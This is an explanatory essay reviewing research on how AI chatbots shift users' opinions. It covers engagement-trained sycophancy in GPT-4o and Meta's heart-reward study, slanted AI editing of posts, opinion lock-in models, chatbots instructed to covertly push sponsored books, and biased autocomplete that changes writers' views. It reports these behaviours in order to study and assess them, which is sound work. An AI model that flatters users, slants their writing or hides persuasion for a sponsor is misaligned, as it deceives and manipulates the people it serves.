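ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But the approach clearly increased the number of people using ChatGPT each day, according to another part of the report that Low (2025) reposted. One person who had worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump.

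OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people get what they came for. It does pay attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a reasonable measure of a tool's usefulness, but people also return to things they feel unable to give up.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a Llama model partly on the heart emojis that people add to replies from Meta's chatbot. They chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts were more closely linked to people still using the chatbot one to two weeks later. Among new users, the odds of staying were 8% higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of their feedback that was hearts. This is only a correlation, and people who already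 liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to send hearts and to stay.

The researchers trained a separate model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on real users. Compared with the version that had no reward for hearts, users gave 9.7% more hearts when the reward had a small weight and 28% more when the weight was three times as large. Only about 1 message in 1,000 gets a heart, so a 28% increase is roughly 3 extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

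The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Too much weight on hearts led the model to repeat endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often send hearts when they say goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also scored lower on helpfulness and safety, partly because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, even if it is right to refuse.

### Do simulated users exaggerate the problem?

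Meta's results are far milder than those from simulated users, which supports the objection that the simulations exaggerate. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study consistently rewarded harmful replies, whereas real people rate few replies and do so for many different reasons. Real users also notice some of the flattery. Many complained about the April update after its release, although it had performed well in the A/B test.

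Still, Williams and colleagues' argument requires only that a small minority of real users behave like the simulated ones. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on ratings from real people can make a model better at convincing them that wrong answers are right. And developers may use simulated users to train models, not just for research. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of work that finds this method promising. A model trained this way would learn to do whatever its simulated users reward, whether or not real users would reward it too.

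The comparison with Meta isn't quite fair either, because Han and colleagues measured average reactions and looked for visible changes in the replies. If the chatbot had behaved badly with only 2% of people, those averages would probably have looked normal. Detecting such behavior would require comparing how the model treats different kinds of users, particularly those most likely to reward bad advice. But the simulations can't show whether real conversations contain clear enough cues for a model to learn to target them.

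Developers also train against flattery, which clearly helps. OpenAI's primary reward signal restrained sycophancy until other changes weakened it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. But flattery is relatively easy to train against because a reader can recognise it in a single reply. A chatbot that slowly makes people more dependent or more extreme might never write a reply that looks wrong by itself.

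Training against flattery also has a commercial cost. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at roughly 100,000 people. Some of them objected that the newer GPT-5.2 didn't understand them the same way. Their ratings would look the same whether they had always wanted a chatbot like GPT-4o or had learned to want one by using it.

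## How could the loop change the opinions of a whole population?

A slight slant in an AI's output can grow as it spreads through a population, because people whose opinions have shifted influence others, including people who never use the AI. In mathematical models, this can move the average opinion several times as far as the AI moved any single message. Opinions also become more alike in some models, while opposing camps stay apart in others. There is little evidence from real populations, and the best-known analysis tracks the topics people raise with ChatGPT, not their opinions.

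### How a slant spreads between people

Researchers often describe the spread of opinions with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which dates from 1990. Each person has a starting opinion and repeatedly averages it with the opinions they see around them:

new opinion = (1 − weight) × starting opinion + weight × average opinion seen

Suppose a woman starts at 40 on a 100-point scale and her friends average 60. If she gives their average a weight of 0.8 and her starting opinion a weight of 0.2, her new opinion is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 56. Her friends update in the same way, and the process repeats until opinions stop changing. People usually end up closer together but still disagree, because every update gives some weight to their starting opinions.

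Now suppose an AI edits every message and makes it 2 points more favourable to some policy. With a weight of 0.8, everyone moves up by 1.6 points in the first round. Their next messages start 1.6 points higher and the AI adds another 2, so people see messages 3.6 points above the original level and move to 2.9 points above it. The shift keeps growing, but by less each time, and settles at:

final shift = weight × slant / (1 − weight) = 0.8 × 2 / 0.2 = 8 points

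How much the network amplifies the slant depends on the weight people give to what they see, relative to their starting opinions. At a weight of 0.5, the final shift is 2 points, the same as the slant in a single message. The network amplifies the slant only if the weight is above 0.5.

This example assumes that everyone gives the same weight to what they see, that the AI edits every message by the same amount, and that nobody notices or rejects the edits. It also ignores news, events and the limits of the opinion scale. If the AI edited a random quarter of the messages, the final shift would be 2 points instead of 8. The shift would disappear if the editing stopped, because people's starting opinions never change in this model.

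*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* analyses a more realistic case, in which the AI pulls each message towards a fixed position. Suppose the average opinion is 50 and the AI moves every message a tenth of the way towards 70. At first this adds 2 points on average, as before, but the pull weakens as people approach 70. With a weight of 0.8, the average opinion settles 5.7 points above where it started.

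It is unclear how well such models describe social media. *Cascade-driven opinion dynamics on social networks* (2025) notes that researchers have validated the Friedkin-Johnsen model in offline discussions, but people online mostly see each other's opinions indirectly, through posts, comments and shares.

### Do AI editors slant what people write?

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* tested this with nine language models from five families. The models received human-written arguments and social media posts on 13 contested topics, such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy, with instructions to draft a post from an argument or improve an existing post while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored how strongly each text supported or opposed its topic, before and after the edit.

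The models slanted posts on most topics. When Google's Gemma 3 improved posts, it made them more favourable on every topic except atheism. This included posts about both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which suggests that part of the slant is a general preference for positive language rather than a political leaning. The sample was balanced between supporters and opponents of each topic, so a model that only made everyone sound more emphatic should have shown little average slant.

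Models from different companies had similar slants, so competing chatbots may push their users' opinions in the same direction. A model's slant correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinion it gave when asked directly. For example, the models expressed a favourable opinion of atheism but tended to make posts less favourable to it when editing them.

The researchers then simulated Gemma's edits on a real Twitter network with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. The AI edited every post by some users and none by the others. When it edited the posts of 60% of users, the average opinion on abortion always moved toward the AI's slant. In the most extreme case, it moved 8.9 times as far as one round of editing would have moved users' starting opinions. The shift was largest when people were easily influenced and the population was almost evenly divided, with the AI favouring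 the slightly smaller side.

The figure of 8.9 is therefore a maximum under favourable assumptions, not a forecast. Few real networks will have 60% of users running every post through the same AI. The researchers also didn't test whether writers would accept these edits or whether readers would change their minds. But the simulation leaves out any effect of a biased writing assistant on the writer, which could add to the shift.

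### A single line in Grok's instructions

A platform can change the slant of its AI by changing the AI's instructions. The same researchers found this when they examined "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to give readers context about posts. They recreated the feature from X's published instructions and ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Another language model then classified the 1,170 claims this produced.

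Most of Grok's claims about pro-life posts supported the post and 4% opposed it, while 35% of its claims about pro-choice posts supported the post and 10% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range from 9 to 38.

They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The guideline to challenge "mainstream narratives" accounted for most of the difference, and without it the remaining bias was too small to detect. The sample covers one topic and posts from 2016, so it can't show how Grok treats other subjects. But the result shows that a company can slant what readers see about a political issue, perhaps unintentionally, with a sentence that doesn't mention the issue.

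### The lock-in hypothesis

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, opinions recover once the AI stops slanting messages. Qiu and colleagues propose a loop with more lasting effects. A language model learns people's beliefs from their text and ratings and repeats those beliefs in its answers. This makes people more confident in them, and the model then learns the beliefs again from those people. The loop could end in lock-in, where a population's beliefs have narrowed and no longer correct themselves.

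Their mathematical model concerns a quantity that nobody knows exactly, such as the risk of a medicine. Each round works like this:

1. Every user makes a private measurement, which contains some random error.
2. The AI combines all the users' current beliefs and tells everyone the result.
3. Each user combines this result with their own measurements, treating the AI as an independent source.
4. The AI learns from the updated beliefs in the next round.

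The mistake is in the third step, because the AI's answer already contains the user's own earlier belief. The user therefore counts the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from the result. The effect of this double counting fades below the threshold that Qiu and colleagues found, but above it, confidence grows exponentially. Real evidence arrives only at a steady rate, so new measurements soon make almost no difference.

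The threshold depends on the number of users as well as on trust, so a large group needs little trust to cross it. With 100 users, lock-in requires trust of just over 0.1 in each direction, where 1 means considering the other's belief as reliable as one's own. With a million users, the figure falls to 0.001. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

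"False belief" here also means only that the group doesn't settle on exactly the right value. The proof shows that this is almost certain above the threshold, but it doesn't show that the group will be far wrong. If the first measurements were good, the final error could be small. The group would still be far too confident, which matters if the early evidence was poor or the facts later change. The model also leaves out conversations between users, fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users, all of which could prevent lock-in.

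### Simulated users who all agreed

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language, using a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to play 100 people and an "authority". The authority read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people updated their opinions according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline would benefit future generations.

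On each topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In a simulation about the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two opposing groups, with an average near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, nearly everyone was around 0.9. Simple averaging would have left the group near the middle, so something else, perhaps the language model's own view of the topic, must have pushed opinions upward.

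Language models are also questionable substitutes for people in this kind of experiment. *More Is Not More* (2026) cites research showing that simulated people tend to seek consensus by default, which would make their opinions converge even if real people kept their views. Results also depend on the model used, so an experiment with one model can't show how a real population would behave. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), simulated people started out divided between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Those played by Meta's Llama mostly drifted towards agreement, unless they interacted only with others like themselves. Those played by Gemma barely moved in 100 rounds, leaving about half at each extreme.

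### Did people's conversations with ChatGPT narrow?

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They used a language model to extract the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

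They measured diversity by how distantly related two randomly chosen concepts were, on a scale where 0 means all the concepts are identical and 1 means they are unrelated. The scale is logarithmic, so in a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 would mean the concepts were clustered in about a thousandth of the tree.

The researchers then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in the user base, shouldn't alter the trend on exactly those dates. On the main measure, diversity began to fall faster, or to rise more slowly, after all three switches they could test, two involving GPT-3.5-turbo and one GPT-4.

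Over the year, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. Diversity across all concepts fell for both models. Among less active users, diversity tended to rise with use, perhaps because they were discovering new things to do with the chatbot or because people who found it repetitive had stopped using it.

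Several explanations other than lock-in could account for the changes after an update:

- **Different users.** A new version may attract new people or drive others away. To check this, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for differences between them. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the decreases were statistically significant. The main measure came close, with data from just 181 people.
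- **Different tasks.** People may use a new version for what it does best. Someone who starts using ChatGPT mainly for legal documents will mention a narrower range of concepts without changing a single opinion. Restricting the analysis to moral, political and religious concepts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.
- **Different replies.** Users respond to what the chatbot writes. If a new version suggests fewer topics, people's messages may narrow immediately, even if the developer never trained the model on what users wrote.

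The last explanation is the hardest to rule out, because each update changed many things about the model besides adding newer human data. Even a perfectly measured drop in diversity on the day of an update would show only that the model affected what people typed, not that people's beliefs had shaped the model and come back to them, as the lock-in hypothesis requires. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped.

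### How predictions can link strangers

A system can change the opinions of a population without favouring any opinion. *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) studies a platform that only predicts what each person thinks and shows them matching content. Such predictions can affect what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that it becomes congested and is no longer the fastest. The platform's predictions instead make themselves come true.

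In the model, people start each round with a mixture of their original opinion and the platform's prediction. They then discuss the subject with their friends, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, and the platform uses the resulting opinions as its next predictions.

Suppose two friends start with opinions of 20 and 80 and give a weight of 0.5 to each other's views. Without a platform, they settle at 40 and 60. The platform then predicts 40 and 60 and shows each friend content that matches the prediction. If they give this content half the weight, their next discussion starts from 30 and 70 instead of 20 and 80, and they end up closer together than before. After many rounds, they settle at 44 and 56. Each prediction reflects the compromise they have already made, so their original disagreement matters less and less. If they followed the predictions completely, they would both end up at 50.

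Through the platform, one person's choices can also affect what someone they have never met sees. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* gives the example of someone who looks at five products on Amazon and then buys a laptop. A stranger who looks at the same five products the next day will probably see a recommendation for that laptop.

The same can happen with opinions when the platform has to guess what someone thinks. For example, it might know the opinions of a group that averages 60 but know nothing about Ben, who starts at 20 and ignores his friends. It predicts 60 for him and shows him content to match. If he gives that content and his starting opinion equal weight, he moves to 40. If the group later moves to 70, he moves to 45, although he has never talked to any of them. Wu and colleagues prove that this can bring a whole population to consensus, including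 people who never listen to their friends.

Full consensus requires everyone to follow the platform's predictions almost completely, which is unrealistic. With weaker influence, opinions become more similar but people still disagree. The model also assumes that the platform measures opinions accurately and that people move towards whatever it shows them. The model describes a recommender better than a chatbot, although a chatbot that remembers its users could influence them in a similar way.

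### Consensus or polarisation?

An older concern about social media is that it drives people's opinions apart. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Digital democracy* (2026) lists, among the main suspected causes, algorithms that mostly show users what they already think. The platform studied by Wu and colleagues also does this, yet its users' opinions move closer together. Between predictions, they talk to people who disagree with them, so the views the platform shows them already include some compromise.

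The result changes if the platform shows each side something more extreme. In the table, the two friends again start at 20 and 80. One platform shows each friend their own latest opinion. The other always shows content at 0 to the friend who started at 20 and content at 100 to the friend who started at 80.

| Weight given to the platform | Final gap if it shows their latest opinions | Final gap if it shows the extremes |
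|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 12 points | 27 points |
| 0.9 | 3 points | 32 points |

*Invented example, using the rules of the model by Wu and colleagues.*

A more influential platform can reduce disagreement or increase it, depending on what it shows. In the mathematical model in *Social Learning under Platform Influence* (2022), a highly influential platform made lasting disagreement likely and polarisation high. Disagreement can also last if people talk only to those who already agree with them, because each group then reaches its own consensus. A platform that guesses people's opinions from the whole population would link these groups, but one that guesses only from similar people could keep them apart.

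Studies of real recommenders haven't settled the question either. Qiu and colleagues cite randomised trials in which recommenders or echo chambers increased polarisation, but also other studies that found no such effect. Reviews of this research haven't reached a firm conclusion.

Chatbots differ from most recommenders because millions of people use the same underlying model. If the model has the same slant for everyone, it will push people in the same direction. This could move the average opinion without reducing disagreement, as in the example where every message becomes 2 points more favourable, or it could draw everyone towards one position. Separate models for separate groups could move those groups' opinions further apart. ChatGPT currently seems closer to a shared model, since the audits around the 2026 midterms found that its answers adapted only slightly to the user's politics.

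More personalisation might preserve disagreement between people, but each person's own views could still become fixed. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, because their threshold applies to any number of users, including one.

### Are people's writing and ideas becoming more alike?

The evidence that AI makes writing and ideas more similar is stronger than the evidence that it makes opinions more similar. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but their ideas were more alike as a group, probably because ChatGPT suggested similar ideas to different people. Individual users had no way of noticing the overlap.

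*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study a similar trade-off. A shared AI can make each person's writing easier to understand but reduce the variety of language in the population. The loop can continue if the AI then learns from people who have adapted to it. Personalised AI can preserve that variety under some conditions.

Similar writing doesn't necessarily mean similar opinions, since two opponents can ask the same chatbot to polish their arguments and still disagree completely. The loss of variety matters more when the AI supplies the argument itself, because people may then hear fewer reasons for or against a policy. It is hard to tell how often this happens. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, most of the research compares text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, which can't show how much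 variety remains when people write with an AI's help.

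## Is AI influence different in kind from other social influence?

Each feature said to make AI influence new also occurs in some older source of influence, such as a friend, a broadcaster or a salesperson. The better argument for a difference in kind is that chatbots combine features that used to occur separately. A chatbot can reach millions of people, as a broadcaster does, and have a private conversation with each of them, as a friend does.

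Researchers disagree about how new AI influence is. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) calls AI persuasion "qualitatively different" from propaganda and marketing, because an AI can search vast amounts of cultural data for the approach that best suits each person or group. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, also expect large changes, but they list reasons why an AI might persuade less well than a person. It has no body language, it can't draw on personal experience when it recommends a restaurant, and many people distrust new technology.

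Here, a difference is one of degree if an older source of influence has the same feature to a lesser extent, and one of kind if no older source has it.

### One source for millions of people

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different friend about a new tax, and the friends' biases are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. Some friends lean towards the tax and others against it, so their biases mostly cancel out, and the average bias is typically about 10 / √1,000 = 0.3 points. If all 1,000 people instead ask one chatbot with a bias of 10 points, the average bias is 10 points, however many people ask.

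Real friends' biases aren't independent, because friends follow the same news and influence each other. This formula allows for that:

typical bias of the average = spread × √(correlation + (1 − correlation) / number of sources)

If the friends' biases have a correlation of 0.2, the average of 1,000 friends is typically off by 4.5 points. The shared chatbot is then off by about twice as much as the friends' average, rather than 30 times as much.

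Using several chatbots would help if they made different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether they do by giving GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. At that correlation, averaging three models reduces a typical error of 10 points only to 9.2, while averaging three independent sources would reduce it to 5.8.

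The comparison with people may exaggerate the gap. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so some correlation between their errors is unavoidable. The human figure also comes from other research, which may have used different questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found shared mistakes in multiple-choice tests too. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, although there were three possible wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement you expect. For example, if one wrong answer is especially plausible, independent models would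 often choose it too.

These tests cover facts and forecasts, and a shared mistake about chemistry doesn't imply a shared political slant. In the experiment on AI-edited posts, which is more relevant here, models from different companies slanted posts in similar directions.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had picked up the models' errors. He used 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The site's forecasts moved towards the models' answers afterwards, but both moved towards the truth, which explained the shift. However, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. It also compared forecasts from before the release with the first ones after January 2023, when the three models in the study didn't exist yet. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little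 reason to copy them.

Television and search engines are common sources too. Millions of people watch the same news bulletin, and a slanted search engine could affect everyone who uses it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could give power to the companies that supply it, even if everyone has equal access, but owners of television channels have long had this kind of power. One advantage of a common source is that correcting one model corrects it for all its users. In this respect, AI therefore differs from other influences only in degree, and perhaps only slightly from television when a country had just a few channels.

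### Nobody else hears the conversation

When a television presenter says something false, rivals and experts can hear it and object. Suppose 1 person in 100 knows enough to spot a false claim. In an audience of 1,000, about 10 people will spot it, and if one of them gets a correction broadcast, the other 990 can hear it. If a chatbot makes the same claim in 1,000 private chats, the same 10 people may spot it, but the other 990 will probably never find out it was false.

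Private influence is much older than AI. Doctors advise patients in private, canvassers talk to people on their doorsteps, and couples discuss politics at home. Unlike most conversations with a canvasser, a chatbot conversation leaves a written record, which the user can show to a friend or check against another source.

Privacy could also make the AI less persuasive. People often adopt the views of those around them, and a private chat has no group to conform to. Burtell and Woodside leave open whether people conform to an AI there. They are more confident that AI can exploit conformity in public, where someone could cheaply run thousands of fake accounts to make an opinion look popular.

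The conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had no bystanders, so we can't tell how much a well-informed one would have reduced the persuasive effect. One would probably have helped, since participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

### Advice and advertising in one voice

A chatbot can advertise in the same sentences it uses to give advice, whereas a search engine usually puts adverts separately on the page, where people can learn to skip them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how much this matters with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The software randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

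Some participants used a search page and others used a chatbot, which ran on one of five recent models from different companies. The researchers varied how the software promoted the sponsored books:

| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
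| Chatbot instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, without labels but with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

*The detection score is the average share of the books a participant identified as promoted that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.*

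The chat format alone made little difference, since the neutral chatbot did not sell significantly more sponsored books than the search page. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the rate by another 34 percentage points. Only 22% of participants in that group reported any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting.

Labels and a warning reduced the rate by 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The labelled group took part a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so this comparison is a little less reliable than the others. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but a chatbot that hid it still sold nearly twice as many sponsored books as the search page.

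The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by adding caveats about other books or describing them briefly and flatly. These tactics were better predictors of someone choosing a sponsored book than praise for that book was. Personalised recommendations also predicted that choice. But the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these correlations don't show which tactics caused people to choose a sponsored book.

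Most participants didn't feel strongly about their choice. When offered a dollar instead of the book, only 30% to 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by about 1 point in the search group. People may be much harder to steer when choosing a mortgage. But the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, while a real advertiser could promote the ones most likely to appeal to each reader.

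The main result, 61.2% against 22.4%, compares a chatbot that argues for a book with a search page that doesn't. A fairer test would also have included a search page with persuasive descriptions or a human bookseller on commission. Without such a comparison, the experiment can't show that an AI sells books differently from a person paid to sell them.

Booksellers on commission and influencers who recommend a sponsor's product also mix advice with advertising, so this difference too is one of degree. It could still be large, because people may be less suspicious of an assistant that has helped them with other things. Burtell and Woodside give the example of "this is the best product ever", a claim that customers easily dismiss in an advert but may take seriously from an assistant they trust.

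### Influence while writing

Some AI influence occurs while people put their own opinions into words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had set the assistant to favour one side.

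People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side in a given sentence. Their opinions also shifted. Afterwards, 45% of those with the pro-social-media assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Few noticed the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% of people said its suggestions were unbalanced.

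Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) followed this up with two experiments involving 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Suggestions in favour of testing moved their opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote without AI. That is equivalent to about 12 points on a 100-point scale, similar to the effect of talking to a chatbot that openly argues its case.

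About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggestions, but their opinions shifted too. This is surprising because in the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none should have leaned away from the AI's position.

Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and this had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so information alone doesn't explain the whole shift. One possible reason, proposed in *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people writing with an AI evaluate the ideas on the screen instead of searching their memory for ideas. People might also infer what they believe from what they have just written, or adjust their opinion to match it. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

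In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the AI's position, but not in the control group. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Scientific American).

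About three-quarters of participants who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The warnings failed, which suggests that knowing about a bias isn't enough to correct for it. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, a warned user could estimate how far to discount the chatbot's replies, but someone partway through writing a sentence has no obvious way to tell how much a suggestion has changed their view.

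The AI in these experiments was much more one-sided than an ordinary writing assistant is likely to be. The researchers also measured opinions soon after the writing, so the shift may fade. The psychology behind the shift is older than AI. Williams-Ceci says the team got the idea for the study from earlier research showing that changing what people write can change what they think.

The closest human counterpart is a co-author or editor who keeps suggesting the next phrase. Neither study compared the AI with a person doing this, so we don't know whether people would have noticed a human's bias sooner. Very few people have a co-author for every email, so AI makes this influence far more common. The influence may also be unintended. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a model can favour an opinion without its developers knowing. People also pass on unexamined assumptions, so unintended influence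 isn't entirely new.

### Memory and adaptation

A chatbot with memory can use what someone told it last month to choose its arguments today. Spouses and family doctors do this too, usually with much better information. Advertisers also use personal data to target people, although an advert can't answer questions.

Burtell and Woodside argue that persuasion works best when it is personal. They cite a survey in which 78% of customers said they were more likely to buy again from companies that personalise, but this doesn't show that personalisation changes people's minds. In the large experiments on political opinions, personalising the argument added less than half a point, and ChatGPT's memory made its answers lean only slightly towards the user's party.

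The more important difference may be how much time people spend with a chatbot. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay that predates ChatGPT, argues that the time available for personal conversation limits persuasion today. It suggests comparing an AI companion to a charismatic and opinionated spouse rather than to an advert. Daily conversations also leave little time for the effect of each one to fade.

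Developers of AI companions try to keep people talking. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot that Microsoft originally developed and designed to make conversations as long as possible. According to the company's own study, its conversations averaged 23 turns, compared with 9 in text conversations between people. But long conversations aren't necessarily persuasive, and most people don't discuss taxes with a companion chatbot.

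An AI can also draw on far more conversations than any doctor or canvasser could have. Developers can use those conversations to predict which reply will be most persuasive, though this made commercial models only slightly more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues tried it. Political campaigns already do something similar when they test several versions of an advert. So far, the evidence supports a difference of degree, but not the idea that an AI can find the perfect argument for each person.

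### A speaker with nothing at stake

Your friends have reasons to be careful about the advice they give you. If one persuades you to quit your job and it goes badly, they may feel guilty, lose your trust and have to lend you money. A chatbot faces none of these consequences. It also never gets tired, and Burtell and Woodside suggest that it could have unusual influence over people whom others find difficult to talk to, because it won't end the conversation early. These people may also have the fewest friends to tell them the chatbot is wrong.

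But having something at stake can also make advice worse. A friend may want you to stay in a bad job because they work there too, or may agree with you to avoid an argument. The company behind a chatbot also has a reputation to protect, which is presumably one reason OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. Anonymous strangers online often have less to lose.

Friends also influence each other. In an invented example, two friends start at 20 and 80 on a 100-point scale, and in each conversation both move a quarter of the way towards the other's view. They reach 35 and 65 after one conversation and eventually meet at 50. If the person at 20 instead talks to a source that always returns to 80, they also reach 35 after the first conversation, but then move to about 46, then 55, and reach about 77 after ten conversations. The example assumes that the effects of each conversation don't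 fade and that nothing else the person hears affects their view.

Chatbots can change position during a conversation, and in the debates run by Jiang and colleagues, the model usually shifted more than the person did. But unless the chatbot has stored the conversation, it starts the next one from its original position, and it starts from there with everyone else regardless. Even if the developer later trains on the conversation, the person won't know whether their argument made any difference. A book or a television channel doesn't change in response to one reader or viewer either, but it doesn't give the impression that it has.

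### The case for continuity

People also worried about the effects of novels, radio and television. *Risks from AI persuasion* takes fears about AI seriously, but says that most past fears of this kind turned out to be wrong. For example, people have long been able to fake photographs without causing much harm. The essay also notes that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite all the political messages they saw.

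The essay also argues that people who were easy for strangers to manipulate would have been at an evolutionary disadvantage, so we shouldn't expect to find simple tricks that change what people do in important ways. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that people often keep their ethical and political beliefs even when they can't think of a counterargument. Kalla's experiment, in which eight weeks of covert persuasion had almost no effect, is the best evidence that this resistance extends to AI.

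These arguments are strongest for settled political opinions. The 5% figure doesn't show that messages have no effect, because messages from opposing sides may cancel out, and some may keep people loyal to their party. The evolutionary argument applies to short encounters with people we don't trust, and much less to an assistant that someone has used every day for a year and that has usually been right. The experiment with e-books suggests that people who would defend their view on abortion may have no defences when choosing a novel.

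Even if AI influence works just as older kinds of influence did, it could still do a great deal of harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe.

### Degree, kind and combination

| Feature | Friend | Broadcaster | Salesperson | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source reaches millions | No | Yes | No | Yes |
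| Talks to each person in private | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mixes advice with advertising | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | If its operator chooses |
| Suggests words as you write | Rarely | No | No | Often |
| Remembers you | Yes | No | Sometimes | Increasingly |
| Has a personal stake in your future | Yes | No | Little | No |
| Changes its mind when you argue well | Often | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually only within the conversation |

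Most rows describe differences of degree, because at least one older source shares the chatbot's feature. The last row has the best candidate for a difference in kind. A chatbot can concede a user's point and discuss its implications without any change to the model that will talk to everyone else. A call centre with a fixed script comes close, but its staff can still learn from a customer or complain about the script. The experiments measured how much people's opinions changed, but not whether they changed because the AI seemed to concede, so it is unclear how much this difference affects people's opinions.

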